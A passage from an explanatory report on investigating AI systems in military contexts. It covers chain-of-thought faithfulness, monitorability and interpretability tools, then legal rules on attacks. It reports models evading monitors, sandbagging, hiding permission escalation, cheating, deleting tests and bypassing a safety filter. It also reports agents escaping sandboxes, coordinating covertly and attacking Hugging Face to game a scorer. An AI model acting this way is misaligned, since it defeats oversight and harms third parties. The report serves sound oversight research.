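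| DeepSeek-R1 | 74.8 | 94.8 | 95.5 | 72.5 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 68.3 | 98.9 | 99.3 | 79.9 |
| Seed-1.6-Flash | 39.7 | 37.1 | 59.5 | 29.8 |

Qwen3.5-27B ranks first of 12 models for faithfulness by the keyword method but seventh by the strict one, so a military force comparing models would have to score them all by the same method. Size is a poor guide to faithfulness, because the number of weights a model uses at a time explained only 7 percent of the variation.

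The last two columns are relevant to the 02:00 case. An operator who saw only GPT-OSS-120B's final answers would never have learned about the hint, although it appeared in 93 percent of the chains of thought. Young interprets the gap as a sign that models suppress the acknowledgment. A more mundane explanation is that the question asked for one option, and a short answer leaves little room for anything else. Either way, an investigator who has only the summary from the operator's screen lacks most of the evidence.

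### What a clean result leaves open

The hint test covers only influences that a researcher thought of planting. It also uses exam questions with four options, whereas an agent's decision may depend on dozens of earlier tool results. Some answers counted as influenced by the hint may have changed only because the prompt's wording changed, which can happen when the model was already unsure. In those cases, the hint had no influence for the model to acknowledge.

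*Reasoning in Two Dimensions* (2026) measures faithfulness without hints. It compares the reasoning steps whose meaning supports an answer with the steps that help to predict it. Answers that depended more on steps whose meaning did not support them tended to be more uncertain, with correlations between 0.33 and 0.80. This dependence had no consistent link with whether the answer was correct. An investigator who confirms that an intruder was on the logistics server has therefore not confirmed that the agent isolated the server for the reason it stated.

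A chain of thought can also state the model's reasons openly and still mislead a reader who doesn't know the task. *Emergent Unfaithfulness* (2026) examined models that had to produce output faithful to a source document, a different sense of "faithful" from the one used here. In 65.1 percent of a Claude Sonnet model's chains of thought, the text contained an argument that the source was misinformation, and the model then departed from it. GPT-4o more often departed from the source without mentioning it. An intelligence officer who wanted an exact summary of enemy propaganda could receive a corrected version, supported by reasoning that looks responsible. A reviewer would notice the change only by also reading the original instruction.

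### Astra's reduced monitorability

A chain of thought can omit most of a model's computation and still reveal an attempt at sabotage. Researchers therefore also measure monitorability, which is how well someone reading the text can detect misbehaviour. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), published on 3 September with GPT-6 Astra, one of the most capable models now available, states that Astra's monitorability is lower than that of its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra has more control over what appears in its chain of thought and is less likely to include incriminating information. When OpenAI instructed it to evade monitoring, it could deliberately underperform on tests without detection, and the company's monitors sometimes missed acts of sabotage. According to The Stack's *OpenAI admits "monitorability" has tumbled for its new Astra model*, the system card, a safety report released with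 the model, describes the decrease as "substantial" and reports it across most output lengths.

OpenAI found no sign of messages hidden inside ordinary-looking text, and it thinks the risk may be largely limited to tasks that need little reasoning. Its findings come mostly from tests in which the model was told to evade the monitors. In OpenAI's other tests, Astra broke security and safety restrictions less often than Sol, and it received about half as many flags for serious misbehaviour in a simulation of more than 54,000 internal coding tasks.

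That last comparison is hard to interpret if the monitor relied on the chain of thought. In an invented example, Sol misbehaves in 100 tasks and the monitor catches 80 of them, while Astra misbehaves in 80 and the monitor catches 40. Astra then has half as many flags but only a fifth less misbehaviour. Astra may well be better behaved, but a count of flags means little without an estimate of what the monitor misses. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), as revised on 9 September, states that the absence of observed failures does not establish that the model is reliable across settings. It also makes clear that OpenAI measured reasoning about grading and monitoring only where the model wrote it down.

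Future models may write down less of their reasoning. Fortune (2026) reported that Astra uses looped transformers, a design that can run the same layers several times before producing the next piece of text. Several safety experts were alarmed, mainly because they feared that other companies would copy the design and extend it until nobody could read a model's reasoning steps. OpenAI itself concluded from its results that auditing techniques that go beyond the chain of thought are important.

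### From activations to labelled features

Activations are the obvious place to look next, but superposition makes individual units hard to interpret. A sparse autoencoder is a small extra network that rewrites a model's activations as a short list of features, each of which ideally stands for one concept. For example, the earlier toy network stored a heavy upload as (1, 0), a new destination as (−0.5, 0.87) and a late hour as (−0.5, −0.87). Suppose its two activations are now −0.4 and 0.7.

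1. **Encode.** The autoencoder multiplies the activations by each concept's pair of numbers and adds the results. The upload gets −0.4, the new destination 0.81 and the late hour −0.41.
2. **Keep few features.** It replaces the negative values with zero, which leaves only the new destination.
3. **Reconstruct.** It multiplies 0.81 by (−0.5, 0.87) and gets roughly (−0.4, 0.7), the original activations.
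4. **Label.** In a real network, the features come without names. Researchers collect the passages of text in which a feature is strongest, and a person or another language model writes a label for it.
5. **Test.** Researchers strengthen or weaken the feature while the model is running, which they call steering, and observe whether the output changes as the label would predict.

Training finds the pairs of numbers in the first place. A common version minimises

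loss = (original − reconstruction)² + λ × (sum of feature strengths)

A larger λ produces a shorter list of features and a less accurate reconstruction. If a heavy upload and a new destination are both present at full strength, the toy version finds both but reports each at half strength. Real autoencoders also leave part of the activations unexplained, and nobody knows in advance whether that part matters.

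### Looking inside Claude Mythos Preview

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) describes how the company applied these methods to Claude Mythos Preview, a model it offered only to selected partners for defensive cybersecurity. Anthropic trained a sparse autoencoder on one layer, about two thirds of the way through the network. It also made a tool it calls an activation verbalizer by training an earlier version of the model to describe activations in plain language. The verbalizer can invent details, so Anthropic relies on it only when the same concept keeps recurring.

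The company periodically sampled transcripts from the later stages of training to find ones worth reading. It chose features related to deception, unsafe behaviour and similar concepts, and recorded each feature's highest value in each transcript. Software flagged any transcript with a value in the top 1 percent of a comparison set. A program based on Claude then grouped the flagged transcripts and discarded uninteresting ones, such as fiction about deceit, and people read the most worrying groups.

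The discarding is essential. If Anthropic had tracked 100 independent features, each flagging 1 percent of ordinary transcripts, about 63 percent of those transcripts (1 − 0.99^100) would have had at least one flag. Because of the selection, the remaining episodes show what the model sometimes did, but not how often.

The company also examined transcripts of known misbehaviour, including some from its own staff's use of the model. Four episodes from early versions show how the written text compared with the internal evidence:

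| What the model did | What it wrote | What the internal tools indicated |
|---|---|---|
| Gave itself file permissions it was not supposed to have, then removed the code responsible | The removal would keep later file comparisons clean | Strategic manipulation, and a "cleanup to avoid detection" |
| Submitted an answer it had come across in records that were off limits | Its margin of error should look "tight but not implausibly tight" | Cheating and avoiding suspicion |
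| Used macros against instructions and marked the script as free of them | Nothing about anyone checking | A trick to mislead an automated checker |
| Deleted a test file despite an instruction not to modify test files | "Removing a file is different" from modifying one | Knowing rule-breaking, and worry about the grade |

In the second episode, the concealment was evident in the written reasoning, so a careful reader would not have needed the activations to detect it. The activations were still useful because no worrying features were active when the model wrote the search that exposed the answer, which suggests that it found the answer by accident. In the first episode, the written reason was technically plausible, and an investigator with only the text might have accepted it. Anthropic has not seen cover-ups of this kind in the final version.

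The two tools' results did not always match. For the deleted test file, the verbalizer referred to grading in about a tenth of the text, but the autoencoder had no active feature for it. Anthropic suspects the autoencoder was too small to have learned one. Anthropic did not test whether this hidden activity about grading affected what the model did.

The two methods gave more sharply conflicting results in a case where a safety filter blocked a dangerous setting in a script. The model wrote a workaround, which the filter also caught. Features for secrecy and evasion were active, but the verbalizer's output described the workaround as legitimate. Anthropic reconciles the two by concluding that the model represented the act as circumventing a check but not as wrong. An investigator could equally cite the features as evidence of deliberate evasion, or the verbalizer's output as evidence of an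 honest misjudgement.

### What changed when Anthropic intervened

Steering provides stronger evidence than a label because it changes the model's behaviour. In one session, a user asked the model to submit a bug fix, but the model lacked the necessary credentials and began searching the computer's memory for them. A feature labelled "unsafe and risky code" was active. When Anthropic weakened this feature, the model stopped considering the search and tried ordinary methods. Strengthening it also made the search rarer, because the model refused the task as unsafe. In some other settings, a moderate increase led to more misbehaviour and a larger one led to refusals.

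The label was reasonable because the feature did concern unsafe code. But the label did not indicate whether a stronger feature meant more danger, so an alarm based on the feature's strength alone would be unreliable.

Anthropic also took real transcripts in which the model had taken a destructive action without permission, such as deleting files, cut them off just before the action, and generated new endings while steering the model. Adding activity associated with calm or relaxed characters produced less written deliberation and more destructive actions. Adding activity associated with frustration, or with a cautious personality, had the opposite effect. Written reasoning may therefore prevent some mistakes as well as record them, and a force that turned it off to save a few seconds could lose both benefits.

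A clean test record is less reliable evidence if a model behaves better when it treats a situation as a test. In another experiment, which used simulated audits, 7.6 percent of the model's turns showed signs that it was treating the situation as a test, and in most of these the text did not mention it. A further 9.4 percent were ambiguous. In about 2,700 turns of ordinary internal use, the company found only seven such signs. Suppressing the associated internal activity moderately increased misbehaviour, mostly cooperation with harmful requests, so some of the good behaviour in the audits evidently depended on the model treating them as tests. The measurement is rough, because a second method of detecting this activity agreed only weakly with the verbalizer.

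### Words the model has not written

Sparse autoencoders are expensive to train, and someone has to label every feature. Gurnee and colleagues describe a cheaper method in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (2026), a study of Anthropic's Claude models. Their Jacobian lens lists the words that a given set of activations makes the model more likely to produce, either immediately or later. For each layer, the researchers calculated how a tiny change in the activations would affect the final layer, and averaged the result over 1,000 texts:

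J = average of (change in final layer / change in this layer)

word scores = W × J × activations

W is the table the model already uses to turn its final layer into words. Suppose that W × J gives the word "fake" the pair (0.6, 0.8) and the word "safe" the pair (0.8, −0.6). Activations of (1, 2) then score 0.6 + 1.6 = 2.2 for "fake" and 0.8 − 1.2 = −0.4 for "safe", so "fake" appears higher on the list. The full method also rescales the numbers.

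In one case close to military cyber work, a user asked Claude Opus 4.6 to find a flaw in an operating system's kernel. When the model failed, it decided to insert a flaw and present it as a discovery. "Panic" appeared on the list at the moment the model changed course, and "fake" appeared before any word in its text suggested deception. Such a warning would be useful to a force that uses agents to search for flaws.

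In another test, Claude Sonnet 4.5 played an assistant reading a company's email. The emails revealed that an executive was having an affair and planned to shut the assistant down that day. Before the model wrote anything, the list contained "leverage" and "threatening", but also "fake" and "fictional". The model did not attempt blackmail in any of 180 runs. Gurnee and colleagues then removed the activity associated with 28 words and word fragments such as "fake" and "simulation". With that activity removed, the model wrote that the scenario was a test in 3 percent of runs, down from 71 percent, and attempted blackmail in 13 of 180 runs (7 percent).

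By the 3/n rule, 180 tests without a failure would have put the failure rate below about 1.7 percent, but these tests were 30 repetitions each of six scenarios that the model often identified as artificial. The intervention may also have disturbed other computations. Even so, the model declined to blackmail anyone in 93 percent of the runs with the intervention, often on ethical grounds.

The lens can also reveal some tendencies that training has put into a model. Gurnee and colleagues examined a model that other researchers had trained to exploit biases in the system that scored its answers, and to conceal this from users. The words "reward" and "bias" appeared on its list even for ordinary requests such as a recipe, and never appeared for a comparison model without that training. A buyer suspicious of a supplier would usually have no clean model for comparison and wouldn't know which words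 to look for. The researchers who trained the model also hadn't used cryptography to hide the tendency, so the result doesn't contradict the proofs about undetectable backdoors.

The researchers do not claim that the method is sufficient for monitoring. It can list only words that the model stores as a single unit of text, and it does not show how they relate. A list with "server", "copying" and "staff" would not show whether the staff were doing the copying or reporting it. The activity it reads accounts for no more than a tenth of the variation in the activations. According to Anthropic, Claude could still converse normally when researchers blocked this activity, although it lost more complex abilities. Well-practised behaviour may bypass this activity entirely, so an agent that has isolated machines thousands of times in training might do so again without any revealing word appearing in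 the list.

### Who is able to look

The most detailed internal evidence about Claude comes from Anthropic, the company that sells it. Anthropic built the tools, chose which episodes to publish and used its own model to sort the transcripts. It has sought some outside views, and its *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* includes comments by the neuroscientists Stanislas Dehaene and Lionel Naccache, who helped develop the theory of the brain that inspired the study. Commentators can challenge an interpretation, but their comments do not replicate the measurements. Hugging Face's *J-Space* reproduces a small example on an open model, which is evidence that the method works elsewhere but does not verify the findings about Claude.

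A force that buys access to a model through an online interface receives the model's text, possibly including its chain of thought, but not its activations. It can still run hint tests. Young made all 41,832 of his runs through such an interface, and the strict judge cost him $48.99. To use a sparse autoencoder or the Jacobian lens, the force would need either an open-weight model and its own specialists, or a supplier willing to do the analysis, in which case the investigator would depend on a company with an interest in the outcome.

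If nobody saved the model's activations on the night, the investigator of the 02:00 case should still be able to reproduce them closely, even weeks later, by running the complete transcript through the same version of the model. This is possible because activations follow from the weights and the text. If the supplier has retired that version or nobody kept the full transcript, the investigator will have only the surviving text.

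## Case reports: reconstructing what AI systems did and why

In the summer of 2026, language-model agents that OpenAI was testing escaped their isolated computers and broke into the servers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Although this was a civilian test gone wrong, it is useful here because investigators reconstructed it from both sides. Hugging Face used the traces the attack left, and OpenAI let outside researchers read what the agents had written as they worked.

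### From a test to a break-in

The agents were working on ExploitGym, a set of tasks that measures hacking ability. Each task gives an agent a target program and specifies one flaw to use in attacking it. The agent shows that it succeeded by submitting a flag, a piece of data hidden inside the target, and an automatic scorer marks the attempt as a pass or fail. OpenAI ran the test without the filters that normally block dangerous hacking so that it could measure the models' full ability. The benchmark's makers estimate that in 30 to 40 percent of the tasks, the specified flaw can't be used to break into the target.

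OpenAI meant each agent to work alone and offline, but all the agents could fetch software packages from one internal store. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) describes what happened next. Two of the three investigators work for METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, and the third works for Redwood Research, an AI safety group.

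On 8 July, an agent with an impossible task worked out that it could leave messages for other agents in the package store. About 1,200 agents eventually used this message board, posting more than 70,000 messages and files. Agents also found a way through the store to the internet. On 10 July, one of them found working Hugging Face credentials that users had exposed online. The next day, agents got Hugging Face's servers first to disclose data and then to run commands. About 700 agents took part. Early on 12 July, many stopped, for reasons Wijk and colleagues could not establish. Hugging Face locked out the rest on 13 July.

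### What Hugging Face could recover

Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on 16 July, attributed the attack to an autonomous system of AI agents, but the company could not identify the model behind it. Hugging Face wanted AI to help read a log of more than 17,000 events. The commercial models it tried first refused because their safety filters could not distinguish an investigator submitting attack commands from an attacker. The company then ran GLM-5.2, an open-weight model, on its own machines and finished in hours an analysis that it says would usually take days. A military investigator who relied on a hosted model could be refused in the same way during an intrusion.

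On 27 July, the company published a fuller timeline, *Anatomy of a Frontier Lab Agent Intrusion*. *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face* (Schneier, 2026) reproduces its summary. Hugging Face had recovered about 17,600 actions and grouped them into about 6,280 clusters. The most valuable record came from a sandbox, an isolated machine for running code, that a customer of the cloud company Modal had left open to the public. The agents had taken it over and used it as a base. While stopping the intrusion, Hugging Face retrieved some of the agents' logs from the sandbox and matched them with its own. The agents had encrypted many of their commands, and Hugging Face deciphered most of them using GLM-5.2.

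The two sides' records agree about when the attack peaked. noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion* lists 3,779 recovered actions on 9 July, 1,135 on 10 July, 7,677 on 11 July, 3,892 on 12 July and 1,130 on 13 July. Traffic on the agents' message board, which Hugging Face could not see, also peaked on 11 July. Because the two records came from different computers, their agreement is good evidence that the outline is right.

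The two accounts agree less about how many agents were attacking. Hugging Face's timeline refers throughout to "the agent", whereas Wijk and colleagues counted about 700. Investigators cannot tell how many agents sent a set of commands if the commands all arrive through one shared base.

Hugging Face was also lucky that its attackers left logs on a machine it could reach. An agent built on the ECHOTRIBBLE plan would erase itself, and a competent state would keep its logs where the defender couldn't reach them. The defender would then have only its own logs, which record what reached its machines but not what the attacker tried elsewhere or wrote while choosing a target.

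People with no connection to either company had even less evidence. *Public evidence of the OpenAI Huggingface AI attack*, a post on the discussion site LessWrong, reports that by the time AI companies announced attacks of this kind, they had removed the traces from the internet, which protects other users but also eliminates evidence. A follow-up post, *Further public evidence of the OpenAI Huggingface attack*, describes a public repository that had automatically captured some of the malicious code. This code made it possible to study how the agents controlled the machines they had broken into, but the post describes its conclusions about motive and attribution as subjective.

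### Answers or the scorer

Hugging Face inferred, with good reason, that the whole intrusion was an attempt to cheat on the test by stealing its solutions. The only customer content the agents opened was five datasets whose names and files suggested a connection with ExploitGym or CyberGym, a similar benchmark.

Wijk and colleagues concluded instead that the agents mainly wanted to understand the scorer. Within hours of setting up the message board, the agents had worked out how the test generated its flags, so they could produce the right answer to any task. But they had read the published paper on ExploitGym and believed that the scorer would also read their transcripts and reject any flag they had not obtained through the specified flaw. They needed to make their flags look legitimately obtained, and they hoped that records of other ExploitGym runs, stored on Hugging Face, would contain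 clues about how the scorer worked.

Hundreds of agents attacked a company to learn about a check they believed was in place. As Wijk and colleagues understand it, OpenAI had not implemented any such check, and the agents could have received full marks by submitting the flags they already had.

To measure motives, the researchers had an AI model label the reasoning of 100 agents that joined the attack during its busiest hour for recruits. One agent could receive several labels:

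| Apparent reason for joining | Agents (of 100) |
|---|---|
| Information about the scorer, or access to it | 97 |
| Task solutions, or records of other agents' attempts | 89 |
| Shared infrastructure or credentials | 66 |
| Opportunistic exploration | 44 |
| An assignment from another agent | 25 |
| Resetting the target program | 25 |
| Helping other agents | 21 |

At least 86 of the 100 must have had both of the first two reasons, since 97 + 89 − 100 = 86. When the model had to choose a main motive for each agent, it chose the scorer for about 60 and solutions or records for about 30. The researchers did not have time to check the labels carefully, and they say the two motives were often hard to separate. On these figures, Hugging Face's inference was incomplete but not wrong. The agents' situation supports the researchers' conclusion better than these figures do. Many agents were already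 confident their task had no legitimate solution, and they had the flags, so a stolen answer would have added little.

All of this relies on what the agents wrote, and a chain of thought can omit what influenced a model, as Young's hint tests showed. There is some reason to trust the written reasoning here, because a search of the transcripts found no sign that agents had doctored it to fool the scorer, and they seem to have assumed that the scorer would not read it. They also wrote statements plainly against their interest. One acknowledged that the attack was outside the intended scope, then wrote, "task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue."

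### Reading intent from network traces

The disagreement about motive matters to any state that has to interpret an intrusion by an opponent's agents. Traces are good evidence about what an intruder touched, but two motives can lead to the same files. Suppose an investigator starts with three equally likely motives and estimates how often an intruder with each motive would open those five datasets and no other customer content. The probability of each motive is then its own estimate divided by the sum of all three. With invented estimates, the result is:

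| Motive | Chance of opening only those five datasets | Probability after seeing the traces |
|---|---|---|
| Stealing test solutions | 90% | 51% |
| Learning about the scorer | 85% | 48% |
| Stealing customers' data in general | 1% | 1% |

The traces nearly rule out ordinary data theft but hardly distinguish between the other two motives. More traces of the same kind wouldn't help much, because either motive would produce them. An intelligence service would face this problem if foreign agents opened the load lists on a logistics server. The agents might be copying the lists to learn where a convoy is going, or studying the system to disable it later. A government might tolerate the first as ordinary spying and treat the second as preparation for an attack.

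Hugging Face also had help that a state would not get, because OpenAI publicly identified itself as the source and named the test on 21 July. Hugging Face's disclosure of 16 July had suggested no motive, and the inference about stolen solutions did not appear until 27 July.

Before that, OpenAI did not know either. *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (Willison, 2026) summarises the account OpenAI gave at a security conference. After the disclosure of 16 July, OpenAI contacted Hugging Face to ask whether the attack had affected OpenAI. On 20 July, it asked for help revoking some Hugging Face credentials it had found in its own investigation. Hugging Face answered that it had already revoked them, and OpenAI realised that the two incidents were the same. If anyone had accused OpenAI on 17 July, it could have denied involvement in good faith and been wrong. In a similar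 case, a government would be wrong to believe an opponent's sincere denial, and also wrong to treat it later as a lie.

Schneier says the incident would have been an international crisis if the model had come from a Chinese company. The agents' messages might have made it worse. One agent had started the board to ask for help with a task it couldn't solve, and other agents handed out the work. The agents appointed owners for pieces of work and used words such as HOLD and VETO to control shared operations. An analyst who intercepted these messages without the background could easily have thought that a human headquarters was giving orders.

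A state should therefore judge separately what the agents did, what they were trying to achieve, and what their owner wanted. Hugging Face's traces were good evidence of the first and partial evidence of the second. They could not be evidence of the third, because OpenAI had never wanted its agents to enter Hugging Face.

### Six days inside OpenAI

Few investigators will get as much access as Wijk and colleagues had. They spent six days on site at OpenAI, examined about 1,300 transcripts with the raw chains of thought, and could question OpenAI's researchers and request more data. They took no payment but accepted free use of OpenAI's models, worth roughly $400,000 by their estimate. Even so, their findings have limits that would apply to most military investigations.

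The first question was whether the transcripts were complete. OpenAI had planned a single two-day visit and began by supplying transcripts it had found by searching for signs of the intrusion. To test this selection, the researchers took 15 messages about the attack from the board and looked for the agents that had written them, but found only three. OpenAI repeated the test with about 300 messages and traced a quarter. Most of the agents' part in the attack was therefore missing from the first 285 transcripts. For the third visit, OpenAI provided a much larger set, chosen by a simple search that the researchers could understand. Of 100 random messages, they then traced 93 to the exact action that had posted them and six more to a likely author. By the same calculation used for test failures, one untraced message in 100 implies an upper limit of about 4.7 percent on the share of messages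 written by missing agents.

An auditor who had stopped after two days would have had no good way to know how much was missing. The method is worth copying because it compares records from two different systems. An investigator of the 02:00 case could do the same by picking random entries from the network's logs and checking whether each one appears in the defender's records.

The transcripts had approximate start and end times but no times for individual actions, so the researchers estimated those from moments when an agent happened to see a clock. Where clock readings were plentiful, half the estimates were within about 12 seconds and 90 percent within about a minute. The worst was off by about nine hours. Even an error of a minute can matter with agents this fast. In one case, an agent announced a risky step and gave the others about 40 seconds to veto it. An investigator whose estimate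 was off by a minute might not be able to tell whether the agent had waited.

About 95 percent of the agents in the attack ran on a research model that OpenAI did not intend to release, and the rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol. After the incident, OpenAI deactivated and encrypted the research model, and said that even its own researchers could not use it. This was sensible containment, but it meant that nobody could restart a transcript just before an agent joined the attack and change one thing, a method Anthropic had used with Mythos Preview. Such a test could have checked whether the agent would still have attacked Hugging Face if it had been told that no scorer would read its transcript. The existing transcripts can only suggest an answer.

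There was too much text for the researchers to read themselves, so they also depended on agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol for most of the reading and checked what they could. If the transcripts averaged two million tokens, or about 1.5 million words, one person reading 250 words a minute would need about 65 working years to read them all. The AI analysts overlooked a large amount of data for one chart, and one of them invented differences between two sets of transcripts. They also tended to adopt the point of view of whichever agent they were reading about. One attacker had used stolen credentials to submit malicious code to Hugging Face under the label "isolated diagnostics". One analyst's summary did not make clear that this was deceptive. A second analyst suggested that the first had, if anything, been too harsh, because the attacker had approval from other agents on the board.

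GPT-5.6 Sol was also one of the two models in the attack. Wijk and colleagues noticed no lies in its analysis but are not confident that they would have detected any. Using a different developer's model, as Hugging Face did, would at least have made shared blind spots less likely, but it would have meant either giving OpenAI's confidential transcripts to a rival's model or running an open-weight model on OpenAI's premises.

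About 7 percent of the transcripts contained small entries that agents had falsified as experiments, and the researchers discovered this only on their third visit. Tamper-evident logs are one remedy.

OpenAI could remove any non-public information from the published findings. It allowed at most thirty word-for-word quotations from the chains of thought, so readers must rely on paraphrases for the rest, and it withheld some figures, including exactly how many agents it had launched. The researchers state that, except where they say otherwise, OpenAI removed nothing important to their conclusions. They also acknowledge that some of their drafting and redaction decisions were affected by knowing that a harsh report might discourage AI companies from inviting outsiders in again, though they stand by their conclusions. An auditor who needs the operator's permission to return is in a weaker position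 than one with a legal right of access.

Finally, the seven questions that OpenAI and the researchers had agreed on did not include whether OpenAI's safeguards were adequate, how training had produced the behaviour, or whether the agents had attacked other organisations for other reasons. The period under investigation ended on 13 July, but the agents' attack on OpenAI's own systems continued after that date.

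### OpenAI's own account

OpenAI published a technical report on the same day as the outside researchers, who had not seen it beforehand. The two reports agree on the main events and on the two models. They differ in emphasis on motive, where OpenAI's account is closer to Hugging Face's. OpenAI describes the attack as a by-product of models trying to solve their tasks and reports that the agents inferred that Hugging Face might host models, datasets and solutions. Wijk and colleagues describe agents that had largely given up on solving their tasks and were looking for a way to deceive the scorer. These two explanations would lead a commander to quite different decisions about using the model again.

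The two accounts don't always agree, even on simple counts. The outside researchers describe an agent that found two working Hugging Face credentials on 10 July. OpenAI reports that an agent found 14 that day in a public dataset. Both may be right if they counted different things, such as credentials found and credentials tested, but readers can't tell from the two texts.

The most valuable part of OpenAI's report covers the weeks before the attack, which the outsiders barely examined. Agents had been using the package store as a message board since May, leaving one another notes there, and an internal team saw one of them doing so around 26 May. On 27 June, a monitoring tool flagged agents scanning the research network. Staff traced the activity to an ExploitGym test in which agents were using the message board, and the staff on call advised that there was no need to stop the test. On 4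 July, the agents' traffic made the store unavailable, and the next day responders found that someone had gained administrator access to it. OpenAI took the store offline, repaired it and resumed its cyber tests on 7 July. According to the report, the leaders responsible for responding to incidents did not yet know about the message board or understand its importance.

People at OpenAI had found the board well before the attack on Hugging Face by reading ordinary records, without having to interpret a neural network. But one team's observation did not lead to a decision by another team. In the terms used earlier for military networks, scale and speed hid more than the models' weights did. A force with excellent logs could fail in the same way if a night shift recorded an oddity and the officer who could have suspended the system never heard about it.

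The report also shows how shared credentials make actions harder to trace. Many of the tests used the same credential to reach the package store. When several thousand agents log in under one name, the store's records can show that someone acted, but identifying the agent requires further evidence.

OpenAI brought in the security company CrowdStrike and other advisers to validate key findings. The outside researchers did not check OpenAI's report, so its account of May and June has had less independent scrutiny than the account of the attack. OpenAI is fairly candid in the report about missed warnings, and these admissions are somewhat credible because a company has little reason to invent its own mistakes.

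### From one incident to a rate

A single case can refute a general claim. A supplier that promises that agents in separate sandboxes cannot coordinate now has to explain why the same thing could not happen with its product. The case also shows a mechanism in detail: impossible tasks, a shared tool that the designers had not thought of as a way to communicate, and a false belief about the scorer. Engineers can look for each of these in a military system.

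The case can't show how often such incidents happen. Of the 533 agents that had been on the message board for at least four hours when the attack began, more than 90 percent joined in. But OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents in total. It withheld the exact number, but if it was 20,000, for example, the 700 attackers were 3.5 percent of all the agents. Neither percentage predicts what agents would do on a military network, where the tasks, the tools and the other agents would be different.

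The 700 attackers were also not independent. Most ran on the same model, read the same messages and followed the same discovery, so the incident is closer to one event than to 700 separate ones.

Known cases are also a biased sample, because they include only those that somebody noticed. OpenAI's report mentions that agents in another test in May used exposed Hugging Face credentials to create a repository and set up a small web application. OpenAI has no evidence of a link with the July attack. Without that attack and the investigation that followed, outsiders might never have heard of the May incident.

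The case is better evidence about investigation. According to Hugging Face's timeline, quoted in Willison's *Anatomy of a Frontier Lab Agent Intrusion* (2026), agents increase "the volume of evidence defenders must interpret". Two well-equipped companies and three outside specialists spent weeks investigating an attack that lasted a few days, and they still disagree somewhat about its purpose. The 02:00 case would be a much smaller incident, but its investigation would probably have one cleared official instead of three specialists with almost unlimited computing.

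### GTG-1002

In November 2025, Anthropic disclosed an espionage campaign by a group it calls GTG-1002. According to a summary in *Mexican Government Multi-Agency AI-Assisted Breach (Gambit Security, Feb 2026)*, a wiki entry on a later attack, the group was linked to China and used Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, to organise reconnaissance and intrusions against about 30 targets. The campaign resembles a military operation more than the Hugging Face attack does, because people apparently chose to carry it out and a state may have been behind it.

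As public evidence, however, the GTG-1002 disclosure is much weaker, because outsiders could check little of it. In the Hugging Face case, the victim and the operator each published a timeline, and independent researchers read the transcripts. For GTG-1002, readers depend mainly on Anthropic's account of how others misused its product. Anthropic was well placed to see what the group typed and what Claude produced, but less well placed to know what happened afterwards on the victims' networks or who the attackers were. Its account may be right on every point, but a government could not responsibly base a public accusation on a disclosure it could not test.

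Outside evidence would be especially important for judging how much the AI system did by itself. Suppose an agent issues 990 of an operation's 1,000 commands and a person issues the other ten. Those ten may include the choice of victim and the decision to steal the files, so the agent's 99 percent share of the commands would be weak evidence of who was in control. An investigator would need the instructions, in order, and the points where the agent stopped and waited for an answer.

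The Mexican case had a different kind of source. According to the wiki entry, one operator used two AI platforms against nine government targets over about seven weeks, and the company Gambit Security disclosed the attack after recovering some of the attacker's materials. When someone other than the AI supplier holds such materials, other investigators can at least ask to examine them, and they can compare them with the supplier's logs.

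### Targeting in the Iran campaign

The US used AI to support targeting in its 2026 campaign against Iran, and a strike hit a school in the city of Minab. These two facts do not establish that AI contributed to that strike, because a headquarters can use AI for thousands of tasks in a campaign, such as summarising reports or ranking targets, without any of the output affecting a given attack.

Investigators could attribute a role to AI only by following the records for that one target. They would need to establish how the building came to be on the list, which data described it, whether an AI system had proposed or ranked it, and what the people who approved the strike saw and checked. These findings could suggest different causes. If an old database entry had marked a building as military, for example, a model that repeated the entry would have passed on the error, but staff working without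 AI might have repeated it too. Investigators would then have to determine whether the system had made the mistake harder to catch, perhaps by leaving reviewers less time for each target or by presenting the entry as more reliable than it was.

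## Legal and ethical argument: may a force use a system it cannot explain?

No treaty forbids armed forces from using an AI system just because nobody can explain its outputs. Lawyers disagree about whether older rules, written for human decisions, effectively forbid it anyway.

### The rules on attacks

The law of armed conflict limits what forces may do during a war. Its most detailed rules on attacks are in Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions, a 1977 treaty. The United States never ratified it but accepts several of its rules as customary law.

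- Distinction requires attackers to tell military targets from civilians and civilian objects, and to attack only military targets.
- Article 51(4) bans indiscriminate attacks. These include attacks that nobody aims at a specific military target, and attacks with weapons that nobody can aim at one or whose effects nobody can limit as the law requires.
- Proportionality forbids an attack if the expected civilian harm would be excessive compared with the military advantage the attacker anticipates.
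- Attackers must also take feasible precautions, such as verifying the target.

Article 36 requires states that have joined the Protocol to carry out a weapon review, a legal examination of a new weapon or means of warfare before their forces use it.

*Algorithmic fog of war* (Kwik and Van Engers, 2021) gives examples of an indiscriminate weapon and of the unlawful use of a precise one. The International Criminal Tribunal for the former Yugoslavia treated the M-87 Orkan rocket as indiscriminate because its users could not direct it at specific targets in Zagreb. A precision bomb can be aimed at a specific target, but dropping such bombs on a whole neighbourhood because one flat holds weapons is still unlawful. In cyber operations, malware that spreads to every machine it can reach resembles the rocket, while a precise tool used to disable an entire data centre to stop one military user resembles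 the misused bombs.

These rules depend heavily on foresight. The Protocol refers to the harm an attack "may be expected to cause", and a commander who can't predict what a weapon will do has nothing to weigh against the military advantage. Kwik and Van Engers conclude that using a fully opaque weapon could violate the law. They accept that the law allows for honest, reasonable mistakes and that one malfunction does not make a weapon illegal. Their paper covers robots and leaves out cyberweapons, so its conclusion extends only to cyber operations that fall under the same rules.

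### When a cyber operation is an attack

Many cyber operations do not count as attacks under Additional Protocol I, which defines attacks as "acts of violence against the adversary", whether in offence or defence. Eric Pouw and Peter Pijpers, two Dutch officers and academics, explain in the Lieber Institute's *AI-Enabled Offensive Cyber Operations* (2025) that an operation is an attack if it can reasonably be expected to injure or kill people, or to damage or destroy objects. Malware that wrecks a generator qualifies, but copying files does not. Lawyers disagree about whether a system that stops working without physical harm is "damaged" and whether data are "objects".

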